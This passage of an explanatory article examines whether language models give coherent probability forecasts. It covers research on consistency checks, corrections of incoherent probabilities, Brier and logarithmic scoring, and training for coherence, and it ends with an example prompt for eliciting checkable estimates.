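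Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score had reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. According to Alexander, top forecasters still put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at only 5% that summer.

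A single 5% forecast that comes true doesn't show that the forecaster was miscalibrated, since one in twenty such forecasts should come true. The run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, but not as strong as the number of misses suggests. Revenue, test scores and mathematical results all depend on how fast AI improves, so someone who misjudges that speed will get most of them wrong together. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a special problem with AI forecasts. Forecasters were also broadly right that AI would not yet have large effects on national income or employment.

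In a scenario analysis, a shared cause of error is a bigger worry than any single miss. Alexander includes AI forecasters among those who underestimated progress. If a model's estimates are based on slow AI progress, every row that depends on AI may be too low, even if the table is coherent.

### Testing on quantities that somebody can measure

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so researchers test forecasting methods on similar problems with known answers. One approach is to score the questions in a long-range set that resolve early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 from a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so readers have no obvious reason to prefer either group's estimates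 for 2100, on which nobody has a track record.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, apply the idea to language models. They are interested in risks that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance that a particular kind of cyberattack succeeds. As stand-ins, they used the success rates of AI agents on three sets of security tasks. They hid one agent's result, showed a model the other agents' results and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number. Each estimate was the average of five answers, with the model playing a different expert for each.

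GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of between 4.5 and 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Their calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 points. Because the models were estimating success rates and not yes-or-no events, this means that estimates in the same band were close on average to the true rates. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates disappeared or turned negative on two of the three sets, so the models had been using the evidence.

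The models were much worse at stating how unsure they were. They gave a plausible range for each success rate, but the true value fell inside it only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. A scenario analysis that puts the probability of a takeover "between 20% and 30%" may therefore need a wider range.

The stand-ins are also easier than most scenarios. Estimating one agent's success rate from those of similar agents mostly means interpolating between known numbers. On one set, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so the model had to extrapolate. Forecasting a new technology or an unprecedented crisis usually requires extrapolation too.

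Lorenz and Fritz then compared the models with human experts on questions without known answers. The models and experts agreed on most quantities but differed most on distant dates and on counts with no natural upper limit. The human panels were also least certain about these quantities, so the disagreement doesn't show who was wrong. In a study of ransomware, however, Lorenz and Fritz traced a persistent gap to wording that didn't make clear which earlier steps of the attack to assume. Once they stated the condition precisely, the estimates became consistent.

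## What should a reader do with probabilities that do not fit together?

A reader should ask the model a few more questions before changing any of its numbers. The total may be correct, like the 130% in the invented table. If the numbers do conflict, the arithmetic doesn't show which one is wrong, but the model's further answers might.

### Ask before correcting

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a firm stays independent for the next twelve months and a 30% chance that another company takes control of it. The total of 120% is an error only if the two outcomes were intended as alternatives, exactly one of which must happen. The reader can first check whether both could happen and whether it's possible that neither does.

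The answers depend on the definitions, so the model's output should include those too. They may count a rival with 40% of the shares as having taken control, but still count the firm as independent until somebody owns more than half. Both statements could then be true at once, so a total of 120% would not be a contradiction.

If both rows use the same threshold, the two probabilities do conflict, and the reader should ask for them again, preferably in a new conversation without the old numbers, because even a user's casual guess made answers much less consistent in Andrews and Sarkar's test. The reader should also reword the question, since a model often repeats its answer when asked exactly the same thing.

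Asking a question in a different format can expose conflicts that repeating it hides. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, put the same statements to small open models as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the two probabilities differed by about 13 points on average, and by more than 50 points for 13% of the statements. These were token probabilities, so the gaps in written answers may be different. The two probabilities were almost perfectly consistent for statements about capital cities, but typically differed by more than 80 points for comparisons of mountain heights or river lengths. The contradictions seem to have occurred mostly where the model lacked the relevant facts. A large gap in a scenario table may likewise mean that the model has little relevant information.

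If the new answers are 88% and 12%, the 30% was probably the outlier. If they are still 90% and 30%, the model's answers imply that the chance of a takeover is either 10% or 30%. The reader can then check whether the decision would be the same at both figures, in which case nothing needs correcting.

### What a correction can guarantee

For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever happens. De Finetti proved this in 1974, as *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) notes. He treated it as a second meaning of coherence, alongside the requirement that bets not lead to a sure loss (*Dominating countably many forecasts*, 2014). In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues extended the result to every "proper" scoring rule, one under which forecasters do best by stating what they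 believe. They also proved that if a set is coherent, no other set can score at least as well in every case.

The table shows how this works for the 90% and 30%, assuming exactly one of the two outcomes will happen. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the firm stays independent | Score if another company takes control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 30%, as stated | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| 80% and 20%, the nearest coherent pair | 0.040 | 0.640 |
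| 75% and 25%, dividing by the total | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 90% and 10%, changing only the second number | 0.010 | 0.810 |

Moving to 80% and 20% improves the score by 0.01 in both cases. Plotting each pair of probabilities as a point on a graph shows why. The coherent pairs lie on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible results. The sum of a forecast's squared errors is its squared distance from the result.

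The shortest path from (0.9, 0.3) to the line meets it at a right angle, at (0.8, 0.2). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the forecast to either end of the line is the squared length of this path plus the squared distance from (0.8, 0.2) to that end. Moving the forecast to (0.8, 0.2) therefore reduces its squared distance to either end by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, or 0.01 per outcome.

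Dividing by the total does not guarantee a better score. It improves the score if there is a takeover but worsens it if the firm stays independent. A coherent pair beats the stated pair in both cases only if it gives independence between about 77.6% and 80.6%, and dividing by the total gives 75%.

For other kinds of list, the gain from moving to the nearest coherent set can depend on which outcomes happen, but it is never less than the average squared change in the probabilities. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 95% to one outcome and 55% to a broader outcome that it implies. The nearest coherent set gives both 75%. This improves the average score by 0.04 if both happen or neither does, and by 0.24 if only the broader one happens.

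The nearest set also depends on the scoring rule, which matters most for rare outcomes. The Brier score barely distinguishes 2% from 0%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, treats a forecast of 0% for something that happens as infinitely bad. Suppose that a partition has three options at 90%, 25% and 2%:

| Method | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
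| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As stated (117% in total) | 90% | 25% | 2% |
| Nearest set for the Brier score | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Nearest set for the logarithmic score | 83.3% | 15.6% | 1.1% |
| Dividing by the total | 76.9% | 21.4% | 1.7% |

The Brier method subtracts the same number of percentage points from each option's probability, stopping at zero. The logarithmic method subtracts the same amount from each option's log-odds, so any probability above zero stays above zero. If the third option is a disaster, the logarithmic method is safer.

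Dividing by the total can still be reasonable when there is evidence that all the numbers are inflated in proportion. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), for example, has a model invent rival answers to a question and state its confidence in each answer separately, then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. If a model is 90% confident in its answer but also 60% and 50% confident in two incompatible ones, the 90% becomes 45%. The idea is that models agree too readily with claims they know little about, and that the total measures how readily, which it can do only because the answers are incompatible.

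### Coherent but still wrong

The guarantee covers the average score for the whole set, so an individual probability can become less accurate. If the true chance of a takeover is 30%, the model's original number was right, and moving to the nearest coherent pair lowers it to 20%. A reader who trusted the 90% and changed the 30% to 10% would also have a coherent forecast, but both numbers would be 20 points off.

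Dragonevskiy moved the probabilities of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to the nearest coherent values, with mixed results. For statements paired with their opposites, the model's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. For statements paired with rewordings, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. The fall is consistent with the theorem, which concerns squared error, while accuracy here counts right and wrong answers. If a model gives a false statement a probability of 45% in one wording and 80% in another, moving both to 62.5% reduces the total squared error but makes the first answer wrong as well as the second.

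The guaranteed gain is also small. For two complements that total 104%, it is only 0.0004.

### Testing an automatic correction

Paleka and colleagues tested whether correcting a model's inconsistencies makes it a better forecaster. They used eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles. For each of ten consistency checks, most models answered 500 sets of related questions, one question at a time.

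Their measure of inconsistency is the improvement in logarithmic score that the best correction guarantees. For two complements with stated probabilities p and q, it is:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Together, the 90% and 30% probabilities score 0.067, well above the 0.01 threshold for failure. The table shows o1-mini's failure rates, then the correlation across models between inconsistency and Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent models tend to forecast worse. In each cell, the first figure is for questions from forecasting sites and the second is for news questions.

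| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complements | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Two wordings | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Implication | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
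| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Chain of three conditions | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Two branches | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |
| All checks together | – | 0.62, 0.49 |

The checks' failure rates are not directly comparable, because some checks are easier to pass than others. Someone who picked numbers at random would pass the implication check about half the time but would rarely pass the complement check.

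The conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy. They did better than the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Those error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. Choosing the best of ten checks after seeing the results exaggerates how good it is, and there were few models to compare. But both conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, while the correlation for complements changed sign. A reader with time for only one check should probably multiply out a conditional probability rather than add up a pair of complements.

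Paleka and colleagues then built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects a model's probabilities. For each question, it writes a related one, such as the opposite, and gets the model's probability for both. It finds the coherent pair of probabilities nearest to these two by the logarithmic measure, and returns the corrected number for the original question. They ran it with GPT-4o-mini, and some versions repeated the correction up to four times.

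The program made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it corrected. The improvement was largest for complements, smaller for rewordings and smallest for the two-branch rule. Correcting for complements and rewordings together improved consistency on both. Neither consistency on the other checks nor accuracy reliably improved.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a gain only for the pair of probabilities taken together, because the program returns just one number from each corrected set. In the takeover example, the program would lower the chance of independence from 90% to about 82%, which is a worse forecast if the firm stays independent. The guaranteed gain is also small enough to be hidden by the ordinary variation in forecasts.

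The best models have become much more consistent since then, but both Potash and Andrews and Sarkar found that consistency still goes with accuracy. No one seems to have repeated the automatic correction with current models, which would have smaller inconsistencies to correct and so would gain less from it.

### Asking for everything at once

The simplest remedy for a reader is to put related questions in one prompt. This almost eliminated the inconsistency in Andrews and Sarkar's test, although pairing loosely related questions increased it.

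*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a smaller benefit. One item describes Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a notebook of birds. The models estimated the chance that he drives a long-haul truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, that both are true, and that at least one is. The chance that both are true can't be higher than the chance of the less likely statement.

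When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash saw all four questions together, their estimates for "both" fell by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to their estimates for the less likely statement. These drops were smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. In another test, the models estimated three exhaustive options together, and Jhang rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. This lowered one measure of error, but there was no confirmed gain in accuracy.

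When a model gives all its probabilities in response to a single prompt, it can fit later numbers to earlier ones, so their consistency is weaker evidence that it has a settled view. Asking for each probability in a separate conversation tests this better, though a single prompt is better for producing a table to use.

### Asking for the combinations

A reader can also ask for the probability of every combination of outcomes, then find each outcome's probability by adding the probabilities of the combinations that include it. If the combinations' probabilities are non-negative and add up to 100%, the results must be coherent.

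Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) show in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* why it helps readers to ask for the probability of each outcome separately and add the probabilities themselves. They studied vision decision models, which answer multiple-choice questions about images by giving each option a probability. When asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, one model gave "upper left" 98%. After the researchers merged that option with "bottom right", the model gave the combination only 31%. Across 3,427 merged options, the probability was on average 11.5 percentage points below the sum of the parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most likely part alone.

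Adding up the original answers avoids this, but coherent totals can still be inaccurate. People tend to give more probability to possibilities that are listed separately, and in a list of eight combinations, seven include at least one of the outcomes. The probability in the "none of these" row may therefore be too low and is worth rechecking. The number of combinations doubles with each added outcome, so it is best to use this method only for the three or four outcomes that matter to the decision.

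### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several answers is safe for coherence, because the profit a bettor could guarantee against the average is never more than the average of the guaranteed profits against the separate answers. But averaging helps only if the answers differ, and GPT-OSS-120B's answers rarely differed when the question stayed the same. Averaging answers to different wordings of the question is more promising, at least for models whose answers change with the wording, such as GLM 5.3.

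Asking for several estimates in one answer is a different method, and the evidence for it is poor. Jhang compared a single estimate with five weighted estimates on problems designed to reveal common biases. Of 45 tests specified in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction, and only one effect, a harmful one, was clearly larger than the minimum set for its test. When the prompt stated that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, the correct answer was 100%. The five-estimate format moved GPT-OSS-120B further from that answer by 10.7 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 closer by 4.2 points.

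A later experiment tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the increase apparently came from the longer request rather than the averaging. The format may matter too. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, giving five unordered estimates nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's error, while giving one estimate first and then five in ascending order reduced it.

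### Why better calibration may not help

Recalibration adjusts probabilities to match how often past forecasts came true. Adjusting each one separately can make a coherent set incoherent. Suppose a forecaster has been too cautious, and squaring the odds would correct this. A partition of 50%, 30% and 20% then becomes about 50%, 15.5% and 5.9%, which adds up to about 71%. Anyone who recalibrates a partition should check the total again.

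Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common ways of lowering calibration error leave inconsistency unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. They measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. A version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on human feedback was slightly better calibrated than the original but 15% less consistent on two-step questions. Telling a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its inconsistency on two-step questions by 41%, but barely changed its sensitivity to rewording.

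Noh and colleagues give a clearer example. One existing training method cut a model's calibration error from 5.6 to 1.9 points, but the average inconsistency when they regrouped the options fell only from 14.8 to 14.4 points.

### Training for coherence

Developers can also train models to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalising a model during training by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against its answers. The penalty can be calculated without knowing what happened, so it could work even for questions about 2100. The article also recommends including several wordings of each question, and suggests that a second model could look for questions that the first answers inconsistently. It contains no training experiment, but it cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the results of forecasts. That model then failed fewer of Paleka and colleagues' checks,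 although nobody had trained it to be consistent.

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text can't remove all inconsistency. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it write 80% of the texts in one style and 20% of the texts in another. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% in the first style and 20% in the second. More data won't change this, because training never compares the two answers.

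Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a betting penalty. In the first version, the model became almost perfectly consistent about statements and their opposites, but two of the four runs lost much of their accuracy. Some of the failed models gave everything 50%, which is consistent but useless. Others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but did not match the facts.

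Adding a Brier-score penalty on statements with known answers largely solved this. With ordinary training, the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its opposite typically missed 100% by about 56 points. With both the Brier and betting penalties, the gap fell to about 0.3 points, and accuracy was 85% compared with 83%. The Brier penalty alone reduced the gap to about 24 points. Results were less stable for the 7B model, where accuracy fell to 51% in one of four runs.

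Noh and colleagues trained their vision models on versions of the same questions with the options merged, split and reordered, using target probabilities that agreed across versions. For the smallest model, this cut the inconsistency from 14.8 to 5.8 points and raised accuracy from 61% to 67%. Training only on the correct answers gave almost the same accuracy but raised the inconsistency to 19.3 points.

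Both studies used small models and questions with known answers. Neither shows that training for coherence would improve a forecast about a firm's next year.

### A request that is easy to check

Most of the checking is easier if the request already contains the definitions and asks for the combinations. The managers in the invented example could write something like this, after a few paragraphs of facts about the firm and its rival:

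> Please estimate the probabilities of three outcomes between 1 January and 31 December 2027.
>
> A: We cut the list price of at least one of our five best-selling products by 5% or more.
>
> B: We have at least 5% fewer employees on 31 December than on 1 January.
>
> C: Another company acquires more than half of our shares.
>
> These can happen together, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%.
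>
> 1. If any definition is unclear, state how you interpreted it.
> 2. Give the overall probability of each outcome.
> 3. Give the probability of B if A happens, and of B if A does not happen. I want to know how often they go together, not what effect a price cut would have.
> 4. Give the probability of each of the eight combinations of A, B and C, including the one in which none happens. These must add up to 100%.
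> 5. If the combinations don't match your answers to 2 and 3, show both figures and explain the difference. Don't adjust either silently.
> 6. For each outcome, name the fact that would change your estimate most.

The request leaves out the managers' own guesses and hopes. To check the reply, the managers can add up the probabilities of the four combinations that include A and compare the total with the overall probability of A, then do the same for B and C. They can also add the probabilities of the two combinations that include both A and B, then divide the total by the probability of A. The result should match the first answer to question 3.

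These numbers all come from one reply, so the model can make them agree by arithmetic. The managers should open a new conversation, paste in the same facts and definitions, and ask only for the probability that the firm will not make such a price cut. If the first reply put the probability of a cut at 60%, the new answer should be about 40%. If it is 60% again, the model is not giving consistent probabilities for a price cut, even if the eight combinations add up.
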